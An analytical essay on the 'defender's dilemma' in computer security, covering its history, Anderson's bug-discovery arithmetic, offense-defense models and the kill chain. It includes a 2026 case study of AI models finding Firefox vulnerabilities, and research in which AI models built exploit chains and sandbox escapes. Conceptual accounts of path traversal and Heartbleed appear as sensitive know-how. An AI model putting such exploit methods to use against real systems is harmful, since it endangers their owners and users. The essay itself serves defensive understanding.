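# The defender's dilemma in computer security and its critics

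## What the defender's dilemma claims

The defender's dilemma is the claim that an attacker needs to find only one flaw in a computer system, while the defender has to close all of them. Security professionals usually repeat it as a maxim. In the version that Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* argues against, defenders "must be right all the time" and the attacker just once. The pessimism behind the maxim is common in the field. For the RAND Corporation report *The Defender's Dilemma*, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organization's computer security. Two thought things might improve within two to five years, and the rest expected attackers to keep the advantage.

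### One server and one flaw

A company might sell machine parts through a website. The site runs on a web server, a computer that anyone on the internet can send requests to. The staff network behind the server contains the employees' machines, the payroll and the customer database. The defender is whoever has to keep these systems doing only what the company wants. The attacker is anyone trying to make them do something else, which can include an employee with a valid login.

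The server's software has bugs, as all software does. Libicki and colleagues put the usual rate at three to 20 per thousand lines of code before testing, and 10 to 100 times lower afterward. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a system's design, code or setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Suppose the product pages fetch pictures by file name, and the programmer forgot to check the name. A visitor who types "../" in front of the name can get outside the picture folder and read a file of passwords. A working method of using a flaw, such as this request, is called an exploit. Some flaws never lead to an exploit. If another part of the program ignores what the visitor typed and always fetches the same picture, the mistake is still in the code but nobody can use it.

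When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a patch, a corrected piece of code, which the company then has to install. The patch protects only machines whose owners have installed it. A flaw that attackers can use before the defender knows of it or has a fix is called a zero-day. According to Libicki and colleagues, the black market deals less in zero-days than in "half-days", flaws for which a patch exists but has not yet been widely installed.

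With the passwords in hand, the attacker logs in to the web server and tries to reach the payroll from there. The sequence of steps from the outside to the goal is called an attack path. The company has other attack paths too. One might start with a forged email to a clerk, and another with a thermostat on the office wireless network.

### From a negative requirement to a maxim

The argument is older than its name. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use of information, which they called "a negative kind of requirement". A positive requirement is easy to check, since anyone can show that the parts website takes orders by placing one. But to show that no visitor can read the payroll, somebody would have to demonstrate that the designers had anticipated every possible threat, and a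 single overlooked request would refute the demonstration. Experience also supported the argument. Penetration exercises on many different general-purpose systems had all ended with users writing programs that obtained information they weren't authorized to see, and nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws.

The dilemma describes an asymmetry of proof, in which the defender must show that all flaws have been removed and the attacker must show only that one remains. This asymmetry alone does not establish how hard that flaw is to find or what the attacker gains by finding it.

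Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described the asymmetry of proof as a contest between designer and attacker. Schell, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, had served on "tiger teams" that attacked supposedly secure military computers with official permission. In every case he had seen, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one machine, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. Multics, an operating system with the best security design the team had seen, checked whether a user's request was allowed and then carried it out, but the user could alter the request between the two steps. The manufacturer corrected the flaws the team reported, and the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell concluded that hunting for holes and patching them was a "game of wits" in which the designer must find every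 hole and the enemy "but one".

Schell was arguing against penetrate-and-patch and for a small security kernel that would control all access to information and whose design mathematicians could check against a model. He thought the kernel would free the defender from the contest with attackers altogether. So he offered this early form of the asymmetry as a reason to abandon penetrate-and-patch, not as a law about all defense.

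The most famous wording of the dilemma comes from outside computing. On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party conference. The bomb killed five people and injured over 30, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, but its target, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, survived. In a statement that Mac Eoin quotes in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, the IRA told her that "we only have to be lucky once" and that she would have to be lucky always.

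Schell was writing about many holes at one moment and the IRA about many attempts over time, but the same arithmetic covers both. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Twenty attempts at 5 percent each give the attacker a 64 percent chance overall. Likewise, even if each part of a system is 99 percent likely to be sound, the chance of at least one flaw is 63 percent with 100 parts and 95 percent with 300. But the first calculation assumes that the attacker makes all twenty attempts, and the Brighton case is a poor example of that because police work after the bombing put the bomber in prison. He had hidden the device in room 629 with a long time-fuse 24 days before it went off, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*.

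The name appears in a heading, "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", in the second edition of *Writing Secure Code* (2002), a manual for programmers by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc of Microsoft. The book's contents list on O'Reilly's website gives four principles under that heading. The defender must defend all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can defend only against known attacks, while the attacker can probe for unknown vulnerabilities. The defender must be constantly vigilant, while the attacker can strike at will. The defender must play by the rules, while the attacker can play dirty.

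Fred Cohen, a computer scientist known for early research on viruses, criticized the principles in a review of *Writing Secure Code* (Cohen 2003). On the principle about playing by the rules he asked only "what rules are those?" He called the principle about known attacks "an excellent example of why you need a design basis", but did not define the term. In engineering, a design basis is an explicit statement of the conditions that a structure has to withstand, from which the engineers derive the design. On the parts website, a programmer without a design basis might keep a list of tricks that attackers have used on file names, add "../" when somebody reports it, and wait for the next one. A programmer with a design basis would specify which files the server may hand out and have it refuse all others, which would also stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Cohen also complained that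 the book's chapters on memory overruns, file names, databases and web pages treated these as separate problems. He saw them as mostly one problem, the failure of programs to keep data apart from instructions.

The objection to the known-attacks principle seems right within limits. A defender who reasons from a specification is not confined to known attacks, but the specification protects a system only if the code matches it. Schell's Multics had a good design, and its holes came from the implementation, one of them from a shortcut taken to save time. Cohen's argument therefore supports expecting fewer flaws but doesn't show that a defender can eliminate them all. His question about rules was fair, but it has fairly obvious answers. For example, the law generally forbids a company to break into its attacker's computers.

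In all of these versions, the "dilemma" is an asymmetry, since the maxim alone doesn't present the defender with a hard choice. That choice arises when time and money run short, and Zeltser describes it as having to decide which attack paths to focus on. If the parts company has two administrators and they spend a week checking the web server's code, nobody teaches the clerks to recognize forged emails that week, and the attacker may use either path.

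That is also the closest link between the maxim and the RAND report named after it. Neither the report's summary nor its introduction defines the phrase. Libicki and colleagues instead assume that a security program should minimize the sum of what an organization spends on security and what it expects to lose to attacks. A defender with that aim doesn't try to close every flaw, because at some point the next dollar of protection prevents less than a dollar of loss. The defender has to decide how to allocate resources, and Libicki and colleagues list how much defense to commit to the perimeter and how much to the inside of the network among the core choices.

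### The four premises

In its strongest form, the maxim is that a determined attacker will beat any defender who has left even one flaw open, and that every defender has left at least one. An argument for this needs four premises.

1. Flaws are too many for the defender to find them all first.
2. One flaw gives the attacker the goal.
3. Failed attempts cost the attacker nothing.
4. The attacker chooses the place, time and method, while the defender's duties and rules leave no such freedom.

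The premise about numbers rests on experience like that of Schell, who reported that new teams kept finding new holes after earlier teams had found all they could. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson later made it more exact by counting bugs. The rest of the argument depends on this premise. If the web server ran a program one page long, the defender would still have to close all the flaws, but a few experts could read every line and correct every mistake in an afternoon.

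*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) gives the plainest statement of the premise that one flaw is enough. Bejtlich, a security practitioner who thinks that intruders face a matching problem in staying hidden, wrote that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the whole enterprise. He allowed that some networks might be exceptions but thought that in most places a foothold quickly becomes "game over elsewhere". Suppose the parts company is one of the exceptions, and its web server cannot reach the payroll. The attacker who has stolen the server's passwords now needs a second flaw, and perhaps a third. The defender no longer has to close every flaw and can block this path by closing any one that it depends on.

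Costless failure is what makes the IRA's arithmetic run on to the end. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*, and let each failure carry a probability *c* that something stops the attacker for good: an arrest, or an alarm that leads the defender to close the way in. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

*p* / (*p* + *c* − *pc*).

If *c* is zero, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually, however small *p* is. With *p* at 5 percent, a 10 percent risk of being stopped after each failure reduces the attacker's chance of success to about 34 percent, and a 50 percent risk reduces it to below 10 percent. Computers do make failure less risky for the attacker than it was in Brighton. Schell pointed out that an attacker can perfect the method on a similar machine elsewhere and use only the finished version on the target. How much the remaining risk matters depends on who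 is attacking. Libicki and colleagues describe most malicious hackers as sensitive to costs and benefits, so a harder target may no longer be worth the effort. They add that a system has to be close to impenetrable to keep out a state intelligence service determined to get in.

The last premise covers most of what Howard and LeBlanc wrote. It is needed because attempts take time. With unlimited attempts, an attacker would eventually find a weak point even without choosing where to attack. Suppose one of 100 entrances is weak. An attacker who can survey them all and come back at leisure goes straight to the weak one. An attacker who has to pick blindly, and has time for only ten entrances before the defender shuts the site or replaces it, has a one-in-ten chance of finding the weak one. The defender's side of the premise is just as important. The parts company has to keep its shop open to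 strangers. A careful company also tests a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something else, and the attacker can use the days this takes.

The four premises hold to different degrees for different systems and attackers. When one of them weakens, the attacker may well keep an advantage but is no longer certain to succeed, so it does not follow that only a perfect defense helps.

### Three ways to lose

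People who repeat the maxim tend to say that the defender "loses" without defining the word. It could mean at least three things: that a flaw exists, that an attacker gets in, or that an attacker does serious harm.

A system fails Saltzer and Schroeder's negative requirement if it has even one flaw. For some purposes this is the right standard. Schell asked whether the Air Force could certify a computer to hold secrets while people without clearance used it, and he insisted that the absence of any known compromise was no evidence of security. Whoever signs such a certificate has failed if a flaw exists, even if no enemy ever finds it. The maxim is strongest by this standard, because the attacker's costs and later steps are irrelevant.

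Entry and harm come apart in the model that Libicki and colleagues built. They gave each organization an "external hardness", the probability that it keeps attackers from getting a foothold, and an "internal hardness", the probability that it keeps a foothold from turning into real damage. Expected loss is the value at risk multiplied by the chance that both defenses fail:

loss = value × (1 − external hardness) × (1 − internal hardness).

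In their base case, external hardness is 89 percent for organizations with a few hundred employees and 5 percent for those with hundreds of thousands, mainly because each additional computer or device gives attackers another way in. The modelers chose the parameters behind these figures and warned that they were seeking insight, not forecasts. The model is still informative because it separates entry from damage. If any entry counts as a loss, the largest organizations lose 19 times out of 20. But if such an organization also had an internal hardness of, for illustration, 90 percent, attackers would do it real damage in fewer than one case in ten.

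The attack on the bank JP Morgan Chase in the summer of 2014 shows how much entry and serious harm can differ. The intruders compromised more than 80 million accounts, but they took names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, little more than a phone book holds. At the end of that year there was no sign that they had taken anything more sensitive or moved any money. Judged by entry, this was a major defeat for the bank. Whether it counts as serious harm depends on what the bank was trying to protect. Libicki and colleagues judged that the bank's reputation for guarding customer information had suffered even though little of value was taken, and two-thirds of the security officers they interviewed named damage to reputation as the worst thing a cyberattack could do to them. For a defender who shares that view, a break-in may do serious harm even if the intruder takes almost nothing.

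## Can defenders find the flaws before attackers do?

A defender who found and fixed every flaw first would not need to worry about the other three premises. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson gave a numerical argument that nobody can do this for a large program. His example is artificial and part of its arithmetic is wrong, but the argument still holds when the arithmetic is corrected. It also shows what would have to change for the defender to win.

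### A million bugs

Suppose a product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into the British Army's computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs, control of the commercial evaluation laboratories and a deal to share information with allied governments. These resources give him 10 million hours of testing a year, ten thousand times as much as Paddy.

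If a bug takes *M* hours to find on average, and testing hits bugs at random, the chance that a tester knows a given bug after *T* hours is

1 − exp(−*T*/*M*),

where exp(−*T*/*M*) is the chance of having missed it all that time. For Brian's first year *T*/*M* is 0.01, and the formula gives almost exactly 1 percent. Across a million bugs, that means he finds about 10,000. Paddy has one chance in a million of hitting any given bug, and since there are a million of them, he can expect to find one. At the end of the year there is a 99 percent chance that Paddy's bug isn't on Brian's list.

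In the 2001 paper, Brian instead finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 percent chance of knowing Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high for the rates Anderson had set. He reused the example with the correct figures in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of the 2008 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*. In the 2020 edition's chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, he went back to 100,000 bugs and 10 percent but gave both sides ten times as many hours, so the figures fit again.

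| Version | Attacker's hours a year | Defender's hours a year | Defender's finds and overlap, as printed | The same, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,000 | 10 million | 100,000 and 10% | about 10,000 and 1% |
| 2008 | 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 and 1% | about 10,000 and 1% |
| 2020 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100,000 and 10% | about 95,000 and 9.5% |

The mistake overstated the defender's chances, so correcting it makes Anderson's case stronger. At these rates, Brian has less than a 10 percent chance of finding Paddy's bug within ten years, although the paper says he will have found it by then. He would need 69 years for an even chance, and Paddy finds another bug every year in the meantime. In the 2020 version, the attacker has ten bugs after a year, and the chance that the defender knows all ten is less than one in ten billion. For an even chance of knowing them all, the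 defender would have to test for 2.7 billion hours, against the attacker's 10,000.

Anderson summed up the problem by saying that the attacker has "thermodynamics on his side". The pool of bugs is so large that two people searching it at random hardly ever pick the same one. Brian's huge advantage in hours lets him find ten thousand times as many bugs as Paddy, but this gives him very little protection. He also has to get Microsoft to act on his reports, and Anderson expected the company to start ignoring them long before Brian caught up.

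### Anderson's escapes

Anderson considered three ways out of this problem. One is that most bugs may not matter for security. If only 1 percent do, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find a useful one each year, or a gray market where he can swap discoveries. The attack then takes more work, but Brian's odds don't improve, because he still knows only 1 percent of the 10,000 bugs that matter. Finding a useful flaw now takes the attackers 100,000 hours, a hundredth of what Brian spends in a year.

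A single fix might also remove many flaws. Anderson's example was the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there and overwrites neighboring data that controls what the computer does next. If half the critical bugs were stack overflows, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into instructions for the machine) might remove them all. In the later editions, Anderson supposes that 90 percent of flaws are of this kind, so they can be modeled as one vulnerability. In the original example, if 90 percent of the bugs were removed, Paddy would find one every ten years. This seems to be the most promising of the escapes for an existing product, though Anderson noted that the industry had taken years to "sort-of-not-quite" fix stack overflows and that new kinds of flaw kept appearing.

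The third escape is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. In 2001 Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and operating system vendors need to please application developers. By 2020 he was also recommending what he called the more modern approach, in which the defender accepts that attackers will find some flaws first, watches for what has broken, and repairs it quickly.

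### Easy bugs and hard bugs

The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, and there is good evidence that they aren't. If they were, a program's failure rate would drop exponentially as testers removed bugs. Anderson's textbook reports that in large systems the chance that the *t*-th test fails drops only as *k*/*t*, for some constant *k*. Researchers first saw this in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and have confirmed it in many other studies. Engineers of safety-critical systems have a rule of thumb that getting a million hours between failures takes at least a million hours of testing.

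A mixture of easy and hard bugs explains the pattern. A bug that takes *m* hours to find on average adds (1/*m*)exp(−*t*/*m*) to the expected failure rate after *t* hours of testing. This is never more than about 0.37/*t*, a maximum it reaches when *m* equals *t*. Testers have probably already removed the bugs that take much less than *t* hours to find, and those that take much longer rarely cause a failure. So some bugs usually remain that are just a bit too hard for the testing done so far.

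Suppose that 1,000 of the million bugs are a thousand times easier to find than the rest, taking only a million hours each. Paddy then finds an average of two bugs a year, one easy and one hard. After his first year, Brian knows practically all of the easy bugs but still only 1 percent of the hard ones, so the chance that he knows any given bug of Paddy's rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. But if Brian fixes every bug he knows, Paddy is still left with one hard bug a year, as before, and Brian has almost certainly missed it.

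This affects how to interpret studies of how often two parties find the same flaw. The overlap can be used to estimate the total number of flaws, but the estimate is too low when some flaws are easier to find, because both parties tend to find the easy ones. If two testers search independently and find 100 flaws each, with 10 on both lists, this implies that each found about a tenth of the total, or about 1,000 flaws in all. For the mixture just described, the same method would give an estimate of about 22,000 bugs when there are a million. A low rediscovery rate is therefore fairly strong evidence that many flaws remain, while a high rate is much weaker evidence that few do.

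In the early 2000s, researchers disagreed about whether the flaws in real software run out, and so whether looking for them was worth the money. *Economics*, another chapter of Anderson's 2020 edition, recounts the dispute. Eric Rescorla argued that software is close to the ideal model, so removing one bug hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another. On this view, frequent disclosure and patching were a waste of money unless attackers were likely to rediscover the same flaws. Ashish Arora and colleagues replied with data showing that vendors fixed vulnerabilities faster after people published them. Attacks increased at first, but later people reported fewer and fewer flaws. A 2006 study of the operating system OpenBSD, by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, showed that disclosures of new flaws in its core had become less frequent over six years.

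Rescorla's argument concerns the value of removing one more flaw from a very large pool, while the OpenBSD study concerns the effect of years of removal on one system's core. Both can be right if the OpenBSD core had few enough flaws for those years of work to deplete them. The OpenBSD result has a weakness as evidence of depletion, though, since disclosures would also fall if people lost interest in looking. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, considered a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery so far. They judged that it supported, but not conclusively, Rescorla's claim that attackers seldom hold the flaws that defenders find.

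### When both sides search harder

Rescorla's view implies that extra searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe study how the offense-defense balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it, changes as both sides spend more. They agree that more effort helps the attacker when both sides are doing little, but argue that further increases eventually favor the defender.

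In their model a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender *D*, at random and independently of each other. No new flaws appear, and finds grow in proportion to effort until none are left. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has not found. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

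Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender always put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker's flaw is new to the defender nine times out of ten, so the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. The average rises to 2.5 when each has found five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero when both have found all ten. At first, extra effort mainly gives the attacker more chances to find flaws the defender has missed, but later the defender has missed very few.

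Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the pattern holds under more realistic assumptions, such as diminishing returns on effort. Anderson's example shows the same reversal, even though Brian always searches ten thousand times as much as Paddy. The table shows the results after one year if better tools speed up both of them by the same factor.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds | Chance that Brian knows any given one | Bugs only Paddy knows |
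|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

When Anderson gave both sides ten times as many hours in 2020, he in effect moved from the first row to the second, where the defender is worse off. Brian's position is worst at a hundredfold speed-up, when his yearly hours are worth a billion hours at the old speed, the time it then took to find a given bug. Beyond that point, his position improves very quickly. The same tools can therefore badly hurt defenders at one level of effectiveness and greatly help them at another, so predicting their effect requires at least a rough idea of which row applies.

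Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the model to automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. At the time, people testing and reading code by hand still found flaws that the tools missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the tools' short-term effect ambiguous. More searching could help attackers at first, but the tools might also lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would favor defenders. In the long run, the tools would decisively favor defense if they let defenders find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

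The model depends heavily on the assumption that a flaw known to both sides is harmless. This is true only once the defender has fixed the flaw on the machines that the attacker might target.

### Firefox in 2026

The web browser Firefox has since provided a real case. Its maker, Mozilla, already had a team that attacked the browser continually, mostly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many strange inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Throughout 2025 Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month. Early in 2026 it began using AI models that could find bugs by reading and reasoning about the source code. A scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then got access to an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities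 the model had found.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May, describes the method. Mozilla essentially told the model that a certain part of the code contained a bug, and instructed it to find the bug and build a test case. It ran many such searches in parallel, each aimed at one file. The model could run its tests and discard suspected bugs that it couldn't reproduce. Earlier experiments with weaker models had produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's staff then removed duplicates, judged severity, and wrote and checked the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code.

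Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 needed unusual steps by the victim, and 11 were minor. These figures count flaws, not working exploits. Mozilla doesn't usually build an exploit to check whether a bug is usable, and a single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, 41 of which outsiders had reported. By Mozilla's rough breakdown of the rest, its AI searches found about 345, and fuzzing and other older techniques found fewer than 40.

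One of these bugs had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A third needed only a table with more than 65,535 rows, yet fuzzers had missed it for years. How hard a bug is to find depends on who is looking, so easy bugs can survive a lot of testing, contrary to what Anderson's simplest model predicts. In his textbook, Anderson compares testing to natural selection. If snakes prey on a population of rabbits, the rabbits become more alert, but slow rabbits survive until foxes arrive. Fuzzing had similarly removed the bugs that fuzzers find and left others. A new kind of searcher is therefore likely to find many flaws that earlier ones missed, which gives an advantage to whichever side uses it first, in this case Mozilla.

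Mozilla concluded that the "defects are finite" and that defenders would finally be able to find them all. It gave two reasons. First, the model could find every category of vulnerability that people can find, so attackers could no longer count on spending months of expert work to find a bug that machines would miss. Second, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It took this as a sign that future models would not uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because Firefox's modular design was meant to let people reason about it.

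A finite number of bugs doesn't by itself mean that defenders can find them first. Anderson's million bugs were finite too, and Brian still lost. Mozilla also has to show that searching is now so effective that defenders are near the bottom row of the table, and 271 fixes in one release can't establish that. They show that the model finds flaws quickly, but not what share of the total it has found. The jump from 22 to 271 suggests that the first scan left many flaws unfound, though Mozilla had also greatly expanded its search by then. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not found all the latent bugs and was still scanning selected files and functions.

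Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, writing that the technology favors defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model rests on the same assumption, which can fail. In the fall, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an AI model could attack six successive Firefox releases by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

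By then there was also some evidence on whether the flaws were running out. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reported that Mozilla was still finding bugs with AI and that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 numbered vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity and none critical, according to the Japanese news report *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (Security NEXT, 2026). That one release fixed several times as many flaws as Mozilla used to fix in a month.

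The difference between 271 and 167 does not establish a trend. Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs under one number, and in Firefox 150 three numbers covered 316 bugs. It now gives each memory-safety bug its own number. It has also released new versions more often since September, so each release covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security. The October figure does show that there were still bugs to find after half a year of intensive searching. The rate of discovery may be falling, or better models may be making new bugs detectable as fast as Mozilla fixes the ones it could already find.

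The attack on the six releases offers a little evidence about rediscovery. The test used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and a successful attack took about $1,000 of computing. The model could not use the published fixes alone to escape the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs a website's code. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report, the model found an unpublished flaw for that step independently in each of the six cases. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it.

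Months of scanning with some of the strongest models available had missed a serious flaw that a cheap, public model could find repeatedly, which counts against the idea that Mozilla was close to finding everything. But a searcher picking at random from a large pool of flaws would almost never find the same one six times. If AI tools tend to converge on the same flaws, a defender who runs the attackers' likely tools first can remove much of what those tools would find. Six runs of one model on very similar versions of one program are limited evidence for this, and different models may converge less. The result also doesn't carry over to every browser, since a comparable attack on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

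Mozilla's experience also supports Anderson's idea of removing many flaws with one change. Researchers had reported several ways to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which a program's objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla changed the design so that Firefox freezes prototypes by default, instead of repairing each flaw separately, so it didn't need to find every flaw of this kind before attackers did. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts to escape this way, all of which the change had blocked.

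### A pool that refills

Counting down a finite number of defects makes sense only if programmers stop adding new ones, and browser makers never stop. Anderson's 2020 chapter names deliberate attack and the new code in new versions as the two limits on how reliable software can become. Even if a product reuses old, well-tested components, its new code will cause most of its failures.

In Anderson's original example, Brian finds 10,000 of a million bugs in a year, or 1 percent. If he fixes those and the programmers add 10,000 new ones each year, the total stays at a million. With tools a thousand times faster, the total would settle at about 1,000, and an average bug would last about five weeks before Brian found it.

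If both sides have faster tools, Paddy still finds the same number of bugs before Brian does, but he has less time to use each one. Brian always searches ten thousand times as much as Paddy, so Paddy is first to find about one new bug in ten thousand. With 10,000 new bugs a year, that is about one a year. At the original speed, Brian takes another 100 years on average to find the same bug, so Paddy could eventually build up a stock of about 100 secret flaws. With tools a thousand times faster, Brian would find each one after about five weeks on average, and most of the time Paddy would have none. The time Brian needs to fix a flaw and deliver the patch may then matter as much as the time he needs to find it.

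So a defender can do well without ever reaching zero flaws. For the same reason, searching fast doesn't stop the attacker from finding some flaws first. The number he finds first depends on how many new flaws programmers introduce and how much more the defender searches than he does. If AI helps programmers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, Paddy will find ten new flaws a year before the defender does.

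Mozilla acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that, as AI takes a larger part in development, programs may outgrow what people can understand, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Bugs would then once again take longer to find, and each one would stay useful to attackers for longer. Mozilla therefore considers it essential that people remain able to understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

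In May, Mozilla was also planning to have its AI system scan each code change as programmers submit it. Attackers can read the same changes, because Firefox's source code is public. But they can't use a flaw against ordinary users until Mozilla ships it, so they have no chance to exploit the flaws that Mozilla catches before then.

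## Is one flaw enough? Attack chains and layered defenses

Attackers will find some flaws before defenders do. The second premise of the dilemma is that one such flaw is enough for attackers to reach their goal. This is true of some systems, but on others they need several more.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, fits the premise well. To check that a connection still works, one computer can send another a short message, called a heartbeat, and state its length, and the other computer sends the message back. The vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a web server a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back those bytes plus whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which could include passwords and the server's secret encryption key. The attacker didn't have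 to log in and could repeat the request until something useful came back. Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that an exposed web service may have few lines of defense against an attack like this.

Browser makers try to make attackers combine several flaws, as Mozilla's Brian Grinstead explains in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for the flaws it had found in Firefox. The few exploits that worked did so only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox.

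In a complete attack, a malicious web page typically uses one flaw to run the attacker's code inside the process that displays the page and a second to escape the sandbox that confines that process. It may need a third to take over the operating system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

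An attacker therefore needs one complete attack path, and the number of flaws this takes depends on the system and the goal. Even Heartbleed alone would not have got a thief from the parts company's web server to its payroll.

### The kill chain

The best-known description of a complete path comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense company Lockheed Martin. The paper borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine on hitting targets, where a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Its version has seven stages. An attack on a clerk at the parts company might go through them as follows.

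1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds the clerk's name and email address on the company's website.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit with a program for controlling a computer remotely and hides both in a PDF file.
3. Delivery: the attacker emails the file to the clerk. Infected websites and USB sticks are other common routes.
4. Exploitation: the clerk opens the file, and the exploit runs the attacker's code.
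5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, so that the attacker can come back later.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts a server that the attacker runs and receives instructions from it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies the payroll, or uses the clerk's computer to reach another machine.

A zero-day helps only with the fourth of the seven stages in the attack chain. Hutchins and colleagues argue that the attacker must get through all seven, so "just one mitigation" is enough to break the chain and such attackers have no inherent advantage.

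The evidence is three emails sent to Lockheed Martin employees in March 2009. The first carried a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe knew about but had not yet patched. The second came a day later from the same email address, with the same exploit and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, contained a PowerPoint file with a zero-day that Microsoft did not patch until seven weeks later. The attackers had also changed the sender, the recipients and the subject, from missile defense to celebrities without makeup. But they sent it through the same IP address as the second email and used the same backdoor as in both earlier ones. The defenders recognized the overlap and blocked the email on delivery, although they had not known about the flaw.

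This is a clear counterexample to the claim that one unknown flaw is enough. But the defenders picked it from their own successes, and it depended on careless attackers. If the attackers had also changed the internet address and the backdoor, the same defenses might have missed the third email. Hutchins and colleagues accept this, but argue that changing everything each time is expensive, so attackers who want their work to pay have to reuse tools.

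The seven stages also don't give the defender seven chances to stop every attack. Weaponization normally takes place on the attacker's machines, where the defender has little influence. An attacker who used Heartbleed to steal passwords needed no backdoor or control server, because the reply to the malicious request already contained the data. The last five stages took place in a single exchange of messages. The kill chain describes espionage by email well, but the number of steps an attacker must complete varies between attacks, and an attacker who can choose will prefer an attack with few steps.

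### What an attack costs

Adding hurdles makes an attack more expensive even when each hurdle has a flaw. Gaynor (2018), in *The worst truism in information security*, bases a general objection to the maxim on this point. The maxim divides systems into secure and insecure. Because every large system has flaws, this standard makes every large system insecure and any effort short of perfection worthless. Gaynor thinks skilled practitioners reason more like economists. On this view, defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting flaws undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth.

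Suppose the parts company's customer database is worth $50,000 to a thief, and each working exploit costs $30,000 to develop. If a flaw in the web server leads straight to the database, the thief makes $20,000. If the company moves the database to another machine, so that the thief needs a second exploit, the thief loses $10,000, even though the company hasn't fixed any flaws. The company could also make the database less valuable, for example by storing passwords only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. Gaynor lists both methods, along with monitoring and with protections that make a flaw harder to exploit. A defender who thought the whole job was removing flaws would have no reason to use any of them.

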